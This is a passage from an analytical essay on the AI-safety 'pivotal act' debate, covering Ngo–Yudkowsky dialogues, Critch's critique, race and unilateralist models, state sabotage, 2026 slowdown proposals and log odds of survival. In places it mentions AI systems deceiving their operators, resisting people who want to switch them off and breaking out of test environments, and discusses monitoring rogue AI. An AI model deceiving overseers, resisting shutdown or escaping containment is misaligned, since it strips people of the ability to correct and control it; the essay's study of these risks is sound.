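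Ngo's evidence was that AI had already mastered chess, Go and protein folding without becoming generally intelligent. He expected the same to happen with theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of scientific research. An AI trained only on tasks lasting hours or days might be brilliant at interpreting experiments but lose track of what it was doing after a month, which would make it bad at conspiring.

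Yudkowsky replied that you can't train a system to be very good at driving red cars without making it nearly able to drive blue ones. His example was a language model that had learned to handle about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and turned out to handle about 4,000. The tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo. Ngo's hope also depends on developers not wanting an AI that can work for a month, and they have an obvious commercial reason to want one.

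Ngo then suggested an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this might be slightly safer, but said that anyone could make it dangerous by presenting the real situation as a hypothetical one. Soares argued that a plan that works in a complicated world has to correct itself when it meets obstacles, which might include people who want to switch the AI off.

A reader of the dialogue suggested instead that the AI's operators teach it physics and chemistry but as little as possible about people, and that they test its designs before using them.

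This would partly answer Yudkowsky's objection, because an AI that doesn't know its operators exist would have more trouble deceiving them. But it would also rule out any task that involves people, and testing a nanotechnology design would still be dangerous if the design does more than it appears to.

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to testing their disagreement when Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting how proteins fold. Yudkowsky said that if there were no difference in kind, people might be able to design nanotechnology safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2, the AI that had recently solved much of the protein-folding problem. He didn't believe this, but he called something like it one of the more plausible miracles. He admitted he might not be able to explain how he knew it wouldn't happen.

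### The claim that no weak pivotal act exists

Yudkowsky ranks tasks by how safe they are to give an AI. Proving theorems is fairly safe because a machine can check the answer and the AI needn't know anything about the world. Interpreting data that other people collected is riskier. Doing science is riskier still, since the AI has to form hypotheses about the world and plan experiments. If aliens promised to save humanity in return for a proof of one famous conjecture, he thinks we could plausibly earn the reward with a fairly shallow AI. Without such an offer, proving theorems wouldn't be enough to save humanity.

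His general argument in *AGI Ruin* is that if a task is easy enough for a harmless AI to do, people should be able to do it now. If they can't, it's because of the resistance described earlier, and an AI that can overcome that resistance is dangerous. He adds that people have looked for weak pivotal acts and not found any.

The dilemma leaves out tasks that are beyond people even though nobody is resisting them. Nobody was trying to stop biologists from predicting protein structures, for example, and AlphaFold 2 did it without being able to outwit anybody. Alignment research might be similar, since rival companies have no reason to prevent a solution. Yudkowsky has to reply, as he did to Ngo, that alignment research in particular requires dangerous knowledge, which may be true but doesn't follow from the dilemma.

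Speed might also make an AI useful enough without making it smarter than people. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he couldn't think of anything decisive to do with an AI just barely smarter than a person, except to have it build an aligned AI, which would require the first AI to be aligned already. Yet the fifty uploaded researchers in his own example of a pivotal act are no smarter than people and just have much more time. An AI that did ordinary research very quickly and cheaply might bring some of the same benefit, if people could check its work. Checking would probably become the bottleneck, because people would still do it at human speed.

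Ngo offered two candidates of his own. An AI could help monitor every project that might build AGI, so that the United States and China could work together without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or it could produce evidence of the danger compelling enough to frighten world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky answered that any monitoring strong enough to work was politically impossible. He said that arguments that compelling would amount to superhuman manipulation, and that this was about the worst skill to give an AI that might be misaligned.

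The answer about manipulation is too hasty. A laboratory can show officials an AI breaking out of its test environment without manipulating them or using a superhuman persuader. The better objection is that this may frighten only some officials, or that frightened officials may do the wrong thing.

Others have kept looking, including in a 2022 LessWrong post on pivotal acts from AIs that do mathematics and a 2024 question there about whether bacteria that decompose metal would count as a weak pivotal act. A failed search is some evidence that there is nothing to find, but people who discover a good candidate may have reasons not to publish it. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had a more alignable act in mind than melting GPUs, but didn't say what it was.

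### After the rivals have stopped

A successful pivotal act could still leave too little time. This is the point of Thomas Cederborg's warning about internal time pressure.

In one of his examples, a man called Dave launches an AI that permanently stops every competing project and ensures that the next AI will pursue whatever goal its designers choose. Internal pressure forces them to choose soon. All the proposals would turn out well except one, which is to add up everyone's preferences after rescaling them so that each person's vary in strength by the same amount. Its supporters don't realise that the resulting AI would create a successor that tries to reduce both suffering and the size of the population. People would live long and pleasant lives, but over a few dozen generations humanity would contentedly die out. Whether that happens depends on whether somebody notices the flaw before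 the designers finalise their choice.

Cederborg concludes that people should start studying possible goals now instead of counting on having time later. The example assumes the internal pressure without explaining its source, so it shows only that time might be short. A pivotal act may still be necessary, since Dave's AI prevents an almost certain catastrophe, but the possibility of having little time afterward means that stopping the rivals may not be enough.

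In August 2025 Otto Barten tried to revive the subject with *We should think about the pivotal act again. Here's a better version of it*. The post received 11 points and a few comments on LessWrong, compared with 261 points and 152 comments for the first dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Forum votes are weak evidence of a proposal's quality, but the low response suggests that the revised act hasn't replaced Yudkowsky's version in the debate.

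### Which premises matter most

The case for needing a decisive act assumes that other developers are close behind the leader, that one misaligned AGI among them would be fatal, and that the leader's restraint wouldn't hold the others back. Someone who gives each of these premises an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should think it about 51% likely that all three are true. The claims about limited AI and weak pivotal acts concern what the act would have to be and how dangerous it would be to attempt.

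If a weak pivotal act exists, survival might still require a pivotal act, but it would be much easier to carry out. This would be the best case for somebody hoping to save the world with a fortune, who might then need only money and a fairly ordinary AI. If limited AIs turn out to be no easier to align than unlimited ones, a pivotal act is just as necessary but much less likely to succeed.

If the leading developer is many years ahead, it has time to stop and work on alignment, and it needs to act against the others only if they start to catch up. If it is only a few weeks ahead, rivals are still a danger, but there may be no time to do anything decisive about them. If governments can hold every developer back, nobody has to use an AGI to do so, although stopping development worldwide would itself be as big a change as a pivotal act.

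The premise about one misaligned AGI matters most. If defences can contain most such systems and keep improving as AGI spreads, survival doesn't depend on any single act, even with many reckless developers close together. Step 1 could then be true only in its weaker form, that a pivotal act would make survival much more likely, and whether even that held would depend on how much risk the defences left. A large fortune could still pay for a lot of defensive work, but a donor with a thousandth of the money could pay for some too.

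## What happens when a group plans a pivotal act

Even if survival depends on someone stopping every unsafe AI project, a group that plans to do this could make matters worse, years before it has an AI that can do anything decisive. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), AI-safety researcher Andrew Critch makes this case against plans in which a laboratory uses its own aligned AGI to shut down all its rivals by force. He uses "force" broadly, to include wiping competitors' data, releasing tiny robots that wreck AI chips without hurting anyone, running automated media campaigns until the law closes rivals, and threatening to do such things.

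### The damage an intention can do

The problems start with hiring, because the laboratory needs people who will at least tolerate being the enemy of everyone else in the field. Critch expects such people to distrust other institutions, which will then stop cooperating with them. He also expects them to distrust one another as the team grows, since a new recruit with ordinary opinions will look like someone who might betray the plan. If they get hold of a powerful technology, they'll feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them, whether or not it's ready. In his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that a chief executive should be nervous about employing developers who would override other people's property and borders for the greater good. One of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

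Staff also change jobs, so rivals will hear about the plan. They'll learn that a competitor is willing to destroy their hardware and might injure them if the raid goes wrong. They'll also learn that whoever finishes first means to control what everyone else may build. Both give rivals reason to hurry and take more risks.

One commenter doubted that this matters much, because AI companies already have so many reasons to race. But losing to a pivotal act would put a company out of business, which losing a commercial race usually doesn't. Another commenter argued that the laboratory's attitude is irrelevant, because an aligned AGI would talk its owners out of a forcible act if there were a better option. Rivals would foresee this, the commenter said, so they'd have no extra reason to race. But rivals who expect a raid are unlikely to trust that a competitor's AGI is aligned and that its owners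 will listen to it.

A more careful proposal is that nobody should found a company to perform a pivotal act, but a good person who happens to be able to perform one should do it. The commenter who suggested this thought it wouldn't speed up a race, since good people should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first. The proposal avoids Critch's hiring problem. It does less to reduce fear among AI companies, because they disagree about which of them are good, and any laboratory that pulled ahead would look like a threat to the rest. It also doesn't help someone who wants a fortune to perform a pivotal act, because they have to choose the act years in advance to know what the money is for.

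### The argument Critch rejects

Critch says he has heard the same argument for forcibly shutting down other AGI projects from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. They argue, much as Yudkowsky does, that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an AGI that kills everyone, so the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

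Critch accepts the premise, except that he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". The conclusion then no longer follows, because the premise implies only that someone has to stop the dangerous projects, not that the company with the AGI must do it. Before it builds AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate everyone. Critch agrees that humanity should have emergency devices for destroying the hardware of an out-of-control AI, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan to build them.

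John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Everybody understands what a plague is, no vast industry backs the research, and regulators have enough ideas and frightening demonstrations, yet the world still hasn't banned it. Yudkowsky called Critch's emergency devices obviously impossible in real life and suggested that Critch start with the easier task of getting gain-of-function research banned.

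It's a good objection, though the two cases differ in at least one way that favours Critch. A commenter pointed out that an AI able to overthrow a government threatens the state itself, and states protect themselves. Another replied that COVID-19 had also put great strain on the United States and China. A year later, Wentworth said he should lose some credit for his comment because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on more capable AI, though he still didn't expect a ban.

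Wentworth also thought Critch had made the wrong comparison, because listing the problems that a unilateral plan causes doesn't show that the alternative is better. He believed that aiming for a unilateral act made success likelier by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how other people would react. If that means at least a hundred times likelier, the joint plan can't have more than a 1% chance of success. If the unilateral plan has only a 5% chance, which would be optimistic by the standards of *AGI Ruin*, the joint plan has at most one chance in 2,000. Someone could believe that, but the failure to ban one kind of virology isn't nearly enough evidence for it.

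### Spreading the work among many people

Critch still wants humanity to change course, and his second post is about how to do this without one actor imposing the whole change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters disables any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution built all of it, and a pivotal process if several companies and states each designed, built or installed a part. He doesn't claim that the process would succeed, but he thinks it would be safer because it would change the world piece by piece, and easier because nobody would have to fear or recruit people who want to change the world alone.

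Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he chose "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that a plan can sound milder just because its author has left it vague.

Some other commenters tried to fill in the details. A hardware engineer suggested having a cluster of computers inspect internet traffic and send alerts, in a fixed format, to a supervising machine that attackers couldn't reach directly. People would review each alert before firing anything. But the engineer suspected that a non-nuclear pulse emitter would in practice be a missile with a small warhead, and asked what would happen if the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia. Another participant worried that an imprecise detector would either shut down harmless computers or miss a dangerous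 AI. A precise one would probably need constant updates to keep up with new AI, and each update would give attackers an opportunity to interfere.

So this process seems to need nearly as much coercion as the act it replaces. That doesn't show that every process does, but Critch offers no other example.

Bensinger likes the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating people who discuss pivotal acts as villains. He argued that if there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need such an act, making the subject shameful gives up on survival in those cases. He also worried that a plan with many actors could fail at more points and would slow down the most careful developers when delay would do the most harm. He said that when American regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from faulty tests but caused much more harm through the lack of testing.

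His point about discussion is compatible with most of what Critch says. People can study whether a forcible act would work without founding a laboratory to carry one out, though a rival may not be sure which they are doing. The disagreement about which approach is likelier to succeed is harder to resolve. Bensinger estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance that it will be a process. The commenter he was arguing with gave the same 2–5% to acts deliberately planned as pivotal.

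### A model of the race

A small model by the forum user yefreitor makes Critch's claim about fear and haste easier to examine. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race towards AGI. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe worth −1 to each. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets u<sub>1</sub> and the loser gets a smaller payoff, u<sub>2</sub>. If neither races, both get 0.

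In the main version, catastrophe is equally likely whether one developer races or both do, because the first to succeed immediately takes control of all other AI development. The expected payoffs are then:

- racing alone: (1 − p)u<sub>1</sub> − p
- holding back while the other races: (1 − p)u<sub>2</sub> − p
- both racing: (1 − p)(u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub>)/2 − p

If a rival races, racing is always better than holding back, because the danger is the same either way and the racer has an even chance of winning. If the rival holds back, holding back too has a payoff of 0. Racing is worse than that only if u<sub>1</sub> is below p/(1 − p), so mutual restraint is stable only under that condition.

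In this example, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, so the threshold is 0.25. Winning is worth 0.2 and losing is worth 0.1. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −0.12, −0.04 |
| **A races** | −0.04, −0.12 | −0.08, −0.08 |

Each developer wants to do whatever the other does, and both are better off if neither races. yefreitor says that holding back is never the better choice if the other side might race by mistake, but used software for the algebra and admits to not checking it carefully. The claim looks wrong, because with these payoffs holding back is better as long as the chance that the rival races is below 50%.

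A plan for a pivotal act can upset this in two ways. It can make winning more attractive, because the winner will control everything. If winning is worth 0.3 instead of 0.2, racing alone yields 0.04, and each developer should race whatever the other does. Both then end up with −0.04 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates this with two countries deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. A country loses 1 by building them but can then take 2 from a country that has none, so both build and neither gains anything. In yefreitor's model, whether an AI race has the same structure depends on how much winning is worth.

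The plan can also make losing more frightening. Suppose the value of winning stays at 0.2, but each side now expects the other's victory to be worth −0.5. Restraint is still stable if each side is sure the other will hold back, but a 12.5% suspicion that the rival is racing is now enough to make racing the better choice. This scenario, in which neither side is greedy, is close to what Critch describes.

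yefreitor compares this with a version in which the winner can't stop the other project, so that each racer brings a separate 20% risk. With the payoffs in the table, a developer who sees a rival racing now does better to stay out, at −0.12, than to join in, at about −0.26. A credible pivotal act removes that reason for staying out. But it also has a benefit that the note doesn't mention. If both do race, the chance of catastrophe is 20% when the winner can stop the loser and 36% when it can't. The pivotal act makes a race less deadly and more likely. And if each side dreads the other's victory at −0.5, a developer who sees a rival racing will join in even in this version, at about −0.46 against −0.6 for staying out, though restraint is still stable if each is sure of the other.

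The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the developers choose once, at the same time, and agree about the danger. It also assumes that hurrying doesn't make an accident more likely and that neither developer can inspect or bargain with the other. Yudkowsky would first attack the assumption that holding back is worth 0. If he's right that someone else will soon build a fatal AGI anyway, holding back is worth close to −1, and even a very dangerous race looks better. The model shows how planning a pivotal act could start a race between two developers who would otherwise have held back, but it doesn't rule out that a third would have destroyed the world in the meantime.

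### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups can act alone, the dangers include misjudgement as well as racing. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take a step that affects them all. If each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good, because a mistake by the most optimistic person is enough.

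Suppose five groups could each carry out a pivotal act that would be harmful, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group acts is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. With ten groups it is 65%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may well have paid too much.

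Wentworth defended pivotal acts with an analogy. If you had a harmless virus that made people immune to all other viruses, he said, you should obviously release it without waiting decades for approval. He asked readers to assume that the virus works as advertised. Because of the curse, five inventors who each believe this about their own virus can't all safely make that assumption.

Sensible people can allow for the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* uses voting theory to show that acting on your own impression alone isn't an equilibrium, meaning that a rational person wouldn't do it if they expected everyone else to. Your decision matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others have probably all judged the act harmful. In the example with five groups, suppose a pivotal act is as likely to be good as bad, and each group judges correctly 90% of the time. One group's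 favourable judgement makes it 90% likely that the act is good. If that group then learns that the other four have all judged it harmful, the probability falls to about 0.14%.

This very large correction assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. People who have read the same forum posts for ten years may well make the same mistakes. In that case four refusals are weaker evidence, but the chance that somebody acts by mistake is also lower, and approaches 10% as the groups' errors become identical. The correction also requires a group to know that the others could have acted and chose not to. A secretive laboratory with the only AGI might not know of anybody in that position.

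The opposite danger arises when everyone has a veto. If five governments must all agree to a good treaty, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a harmful one, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 41%. These figures are therefore not a reason to prefer joint action in general, but they are a reason against adding more people who can act alone. Someone who acquires a fortune in order to perform a pivotal act is trying to become another such person.

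### Sabotage by states

Governments may try to stop a group from carrying out a pivotal act without waiting to find out whether its judgement is sound. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for sole control of advanced AI. The methods range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They are mainly concerned with states, but a laboratory that plans to disable everyone else's chips is making the kind of bid they expect states to prevent.

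Whether the threat of sabotage deters anyone depends on how much sabotage would harm the victim. In the race model with the larger prize, racing alone was worth 0.04. If sabotage returned the racer to 0, the racer would go ahead given any chance of avoiding it. If sabotage left the racer at −0.1 and worked half the time, the attempt would be worth −0.03 and the racer should hold back. A state that wants to deter racing has to do real damage on evidence that may be wrong, since an ambitious but ordinary training run could look like a bid for control.

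Secrecy would be the obvious defence, but the engineering makes it difficult. A commenter on Critch's first post pointed out that an AGI might design nanomachines in an afternoon, but people would still have to build the machines that make them. He compared this with the COVID-19 vaccine. Pfizer already had the whole production process and was still aiming only to cut the time for a batch from 15 weeks to 8. A private group that spent months building strange factories would attract attention, and its own government could seize the AGI. Somebody objected that this doesn't apply to a group backed by a state. The objection holds for the group's own state, but other states would still be watching.

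If the act succeeded, the group would also have to survive the response. Melting the GPUs would make an enemy of every government, and they would start building new chip factories. One commenter concluded that the AI would have to be able to defeat every army in the world, and that its owners would then have to govern or control the people who do. The task then no longer looks limited, and the main reason for thinking an early AGI could do it safely was that it was limited. Wentworth suggested nanomachines that are extremely hard to eradicate and attack only GPUs, though he didn't offer this as a realistic plan. The commenter thought people would just design chips that the nanomachines didn't recognise.

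None of this would stop a superintelligence that could complete the pivotal act before anyone noticed, but few people who want to start with a limited AI are counting on having such a superintelligence.

### The route by agreement

MIRI, where the idea of a pivotal act began, has turned to international treaties, but this doesn't mean that its researchers now accept Critch's argument. One defender of pivotal acts said they had given up on the AI-enabled kind because alignment is too hard for humanity to rely on an aligned AI at all. They said people should instead halt AI development and work on enhancing human intelligence. On this view, the plan fails because nobody will have an AGI that can carry it out, whatever rivals may think of the intention.

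A treaty would deal with several of the problems above. In the race model, restraint fails when the two sides are too suspicious of each other, and inspections could reduce that suspicion. States that had agreed on limits would have less reason to sabotage one another. An open agreement would also be easier to recruit for than a secret raid, and it has a better claim to legitimacy. But Yudkowsky himself doubts that countries will agree, and a treaty strong enough to work would have to bind the ones that don't.

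In September 2026 some leaders of AI companies proposed slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination on pace within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

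As the race model suggests, evaluators who can see what a company is training are useful because they give rivals something more reliable than suspicion to act on. But they don't by themselves oblige anyone to stop.

Governments have so far offered less than Amodei asked for. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it's voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two countries, with the next exchange due by November. Axios describes the arrangement in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*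 (2026). The two governments would need a channel like this before they could negotiate limits, but they haven't agreed to any limits yet.

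## Log odds of survival as a measure of plans

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity. He measures dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, so people can increase it only by making survival more likely, even though the strategy sounds like advice to give up.

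Because the post appeared on April Fool's Day, many readers couldn't tell how much of it Yudkowsky meant. It ends with an imagined reader asking whether it's all a joke and being told "Why, of course!" A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and this last answer were jokes. The pessimism was sincere, though Yudkowsky used "0%" loosely to mean a very low chance. Not everyone at MIRI was as pessimistic. In a survey the colleague had run a year earlier, five MIRI researchers gave estimates of the risk of catastrophe ranging from 66% to 98%.

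Step 3 of the argument uses Yudkowsky's measure outside its original setting, to choose between plans, including plans to get rich. Yudkowsky wasn't giving advice about money.

### Bits and the logistic success curve

If p is the probability of survival, the log odds in bits are

log<sub>2</sub>(p / (1 − p)).

A 50% chance is 0 bits, 1% is about −6.6 bits and 99% is about +6.6 bits. Each extra bit doubles the odds. To turn log odds of x bits back into a probability, use

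p = 1 / (1 + 2<sup>−x</sup>).

The graph of p against x is an S-shaped curve, almost flat at both ends and steepest at p = 50%. Yudkowsky calls it the logistic success curve and thinks humanity is in its "basement", the flat stretch at the bottom where even a lot of progress hardly raises the probability.

| Chance of survival at the start | Chance after gaining one bit | Gain in percentage points |
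|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Few people can stay motivated by raising the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point. Measured in bits of log odds, though, raising it from 0.001% to 0.002% counts as much as raising it from a third to a half, because both double the odds.

Log odds are useful for assigning credit as well as for morale. Suppose the chance of survival starts at 0.001% and 17 projects each double the odds, together raising the chance to about 57%. The first project adds a thousandth of a percentage point and the last adds about 17 points. But if each would have doubled the odds at any stage, the difference comes only from the order in which people did them, so equal credit seems fair.

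Even so, Yudkowsky doesn't treat every bit as equally urgent. He says he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival looked about 50% likely, because the probability curve is steeper there. Now that he thinks the odds are far worse, he lets himself try a little less hard. He uses bits to compare projects, but uses the slope of the curve to decide how much to sacrifice for them. A would-be billionaire asked to risk everything for one bit should therefore find out how much that bit would raise the probability of survival.

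### Whether a bit means the same thing to everyone

Paul Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the measure. He thinks it helps people who disagree about how likely catastrophe is to agree about how much a project helps. If alignment researchers had a spectacular success, Christiano might lower his estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky might lower his from 99% to 98%. Measured in log odds of survival, these gains are 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits, so the two agree fairly closely about how much the research helps, even though Christiano's estimate of the risk has halved and Yudkowsky's has fallen by only about a hundredth. Their remaining disagreement is about how much else has to go right.

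Another commenter compared the optimist and the pessimist to plane crash survivors swimming west towards a shore they can't see. The first thinks it's just over the horizon and the second thinks it's a thousand miles away, but they agree on how far they've swum and that they should keep going.

The idea comes from the mathematics of evidence. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, explains that in log odds, people update a belief by adding each new piece of evidence to what they believed before. *Log odds are better than probabilities* points out that doubling a probability, by contrast, has no fixed meaning. It is a small change from 10% to 20%, a huge one from 50% to certainty, and impossible above 50%. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of a combination lock in the dark. Learning that the first digit is 3 gives you about 3.3 bits, because a guess at the whole combination is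 now ten times as likely to be right. You and a friend can agree on that even if you think the lock has three dials and your friend thinks it has ten.

Adding log odds is a theorem for evidence but an assumption for projects, because what one project achieves can depend on what others do. Yudkowsky's own post describes researchers who detect that an AI may be planning to deceive its operators, and managers who carry on anyway because nobody knows how to fix the problem. In that case the detector adds almost nothing to the log odds of survival, but it might add several bits if somebody had also found a fix.

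Another commenter offered a model in which the assumption holds. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds some threshold t. Nobody knows how good the research will be, but the possibilities follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. If its mean is m and its spread is s, the chance of survival is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(m − t)/s</sup>),

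and the log odds, in natural logarithms, are (m − t)/s. Work that raises m by a given amount therefore adds the same log odds wherever the threshold is. That's convenient, since the height of the threshold is much of what optimists and pessimists disagree about.

The result depends on the shape of the curve. If quality follows a normal distribution instead, raising the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.23 bits when survival is 50% likely and 0.38 bits when it is 1% likely. The pessimist would then credit the same research with more bits than the optimist would. No data supports either curve, so bits are probably best treated as a rough common measure rather than a physical quantity like distance.

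Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, looks for a scale on which people should be willing to pay the same for every step. He doubts that log odds provide it, and notes that statisticians use them largely for mathematical convenience. His examples show that the choice of scale can reverse which intervention is worth more. One intervention halves the risk of extinction from 50% to 25%, and another halves it from 1% to 0.5%. Measured in plain probability, the first is worth 50 times as much as the second. But if these are yearly risks and the reduction is permanent, the first adds two years to humanity's expected future and the second adds a hundred, which makes the second worth 50 times as much.

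In log odds of survival, the two interventions are worth 1.6 bits and 1.0 bits, so they score similarly whether the danger comes once or every year. The arrival of AGI is usually treated as a single great danger, so plain probability is the more natural measure.

### Why the measure might favour capital

If bits add up across projects, the argument for trying to become a billionaire is fairly good. A researcher contributes the bits from one project, but someone with a fortune could pay for twenty projects and contribute the bits from all of them.

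Money is also useful when nobody knows which plan will work. Yudkowsky thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because the problem turned out to be easier in some way he didn't foresee, and because people had "the resources and the sanity" to take advantage of it. A donor can wait to see which approach looks promising and then fund it, while a researcher who spends ten years on one approach is relying on one kind of surprise. In a discussion published in November 2021, Yudkowsky said he had a few ideas he could test only by running large machine-learning projects in secret with trustworthy people. He thought any world with a lucky break would plausibly need such projects, and he didn't know how to set them up. A fortune would pay for the computers, but it's less clear that it would produce people he could trust.

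This is an argument for having capital, but most people who want tens of billions of dollars don't have that much yet. To judge an attempt to get it, they have to compare a small chance of success with a large chance of failure, and log odds are troublesome for that comparison.

### Averaging over a gamble

Log odds and probability can rank options differently only when the options are gambles. One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky was recommending anything different from Bostrom's maxipok rule, and why he had used logarithms. Another took him to mean maxipok with warnings, chiefly that the chance of survival is very low and that most plans that seem to improve it don't. The forum user Vaniver suggested that a unit of measurement doesn't have to reflect what one values. People measure wealth in dollars, for example, without valuing every dollar equally.

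On that reading, log odds are harmless. But the reconstructed argument needs them to rank gambles, which requires averaging over each gamble's possible outcomes. One can either average the probabilities of survival and then take the log odds of the result, which is maxipok on a different scale, or take the log odds of survival after each outcome and average those, which gives the expected log odds.

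Another commenter called the second method "incoherent" and gave an example. Suppose a plan is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. The overall chance is 0.55%, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5% chance. But the log odds of 0.1% and 1% are about −9.96 and −6.63 bits, which average −8.30, while the log odds of 0.5% are −7.64. By expected log odds, the plan is two thirds of a bit worse than the guaranteed 0.5% chance, and equivalent to a guaranteed 0.32% chance.

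Ranking plans by expected log odds conflicts with expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions must act as if they assign each final outcome a number, its utility, and choose the gamble with the highest average utility. Here the only final outcomes are survival and catastrophe. If survival has a utility of 1 and catastrophe has a utility of 0, a plan's expected utility is its overall probability of survival. Any other two numbers give the same ranking as long as survival gets the higher one. Expected log odds give a different ranking, so a person who follows them must break at least one of the conditions.

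*On expected utility part 2* shows why consistency matters when a gamble has several stages. Suppose you hold a ticket that will save five lives if a coin lands heads. If it lands heads, you can either save the five for certain or give that up for a second toss that will save fifteen people or nobody. If you'd choose the second toss, you have in effect chosen a one-in-four chance of saving fifteen people, and it would be odd to reject that same chance before the first toss.

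A person who ranks plans by log odds can behave in this strange way. In the commenter's example, they will prefer the gamble if they think only about humanity's overall chance, but the certain 0.5% if they first imagine how the gamble might turn out, even though nothing about the world has changed.

They may also want to avoid learning things. Suppose alignment is already either hard, with a 0.1% chance of survival, or easier, with a 1% chance, and a free test would show which. Before the test, the two possibilities are equally likely and the log odds of survival are about −7.50 bits. After it, they will be −8.30 on average. The test does humanity no harm, but anyone who is trying to maximise expected log odds will count it as a loss of 0.8 bits and may pay to avoid it. (The commenter attributes this to the logarithm being convex, but the argument needs it to be concave, which it is.)

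The opposite happens when prospects are good. If the probability of survival is equally likely to be 99% or 99.9%, the same kind of test seems to gain 0.8 bits, even if nobody acts on the result.

It's also unclear which uncertainties to average over. The commenter asked whether uncertainty about logic should count in the same way as uncertainty about which branch of a quantum universe one is in. Similarly, someone considering a business doesn't know whether the market exists, whether they have the talent or whether they'll be lucky. The expected log odds depend on which of these uncertainties they average over, while the overall probability of survival is the same whichever they choose.

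### A gamble on a fortune

Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival and somebody has a 1% chance of making an enormous fortune. If they succeed, survival becomes 11% likely. If they fail, it falls to 0.9%, because they have wasted useful years and perhaps damaged other people's trust. The overall chance of survival is

0.01 × 11% + 0.99 × 0.9% = 1.001%.

By probability, the gamble is very slightly better than doing nothing. Success would add about 3.61 bits and failure would cost about 0.15 bits, so the change in expected log odds is

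0.01 × 3.61 − 0.99 × 0.153 = −0.12 bits.

By this measure, the person should therefore stay at home unless success would raise the chance of survival above about 99.7%. If the fortune would raise it to 99%, the overall chance of survival would be 1.88%, nearly twice what it was, but the expected log odds would still fall by about 0.02 bits. By plain probability, the gamble breaks even if success raises the chance of survival to 10.9%.

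Refusing to almost double humanity's chance of survival seems plainly wrong if survival is all that matters. Someone defending the gamble should therefore use probability instead of expected log odds, but then the logarithm adds nothing to the argument.

Some gambles score positively on this measure. If failure left survival at 1% instead of lowering it, the attempt would gain 0.036 bits. That is about a quarter of the gain from a certain rise to 1.1%, the same overall chance of survival.

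These results follow from the curvature of log odds. Below 50%, each further percentage point adds less to the log odds than the one before, so a gamble whose possible results all lie below 50% scores lower than having its average probability for sure. Above 50%, each point adds more than the one before, so a gamble scores higher. An even gamble between 80% and 99% gives an overall survival chance of 89.5%, but its expected log odds are about 4.3 bits, compared with 3.2 for a guaranteed 90% chance.

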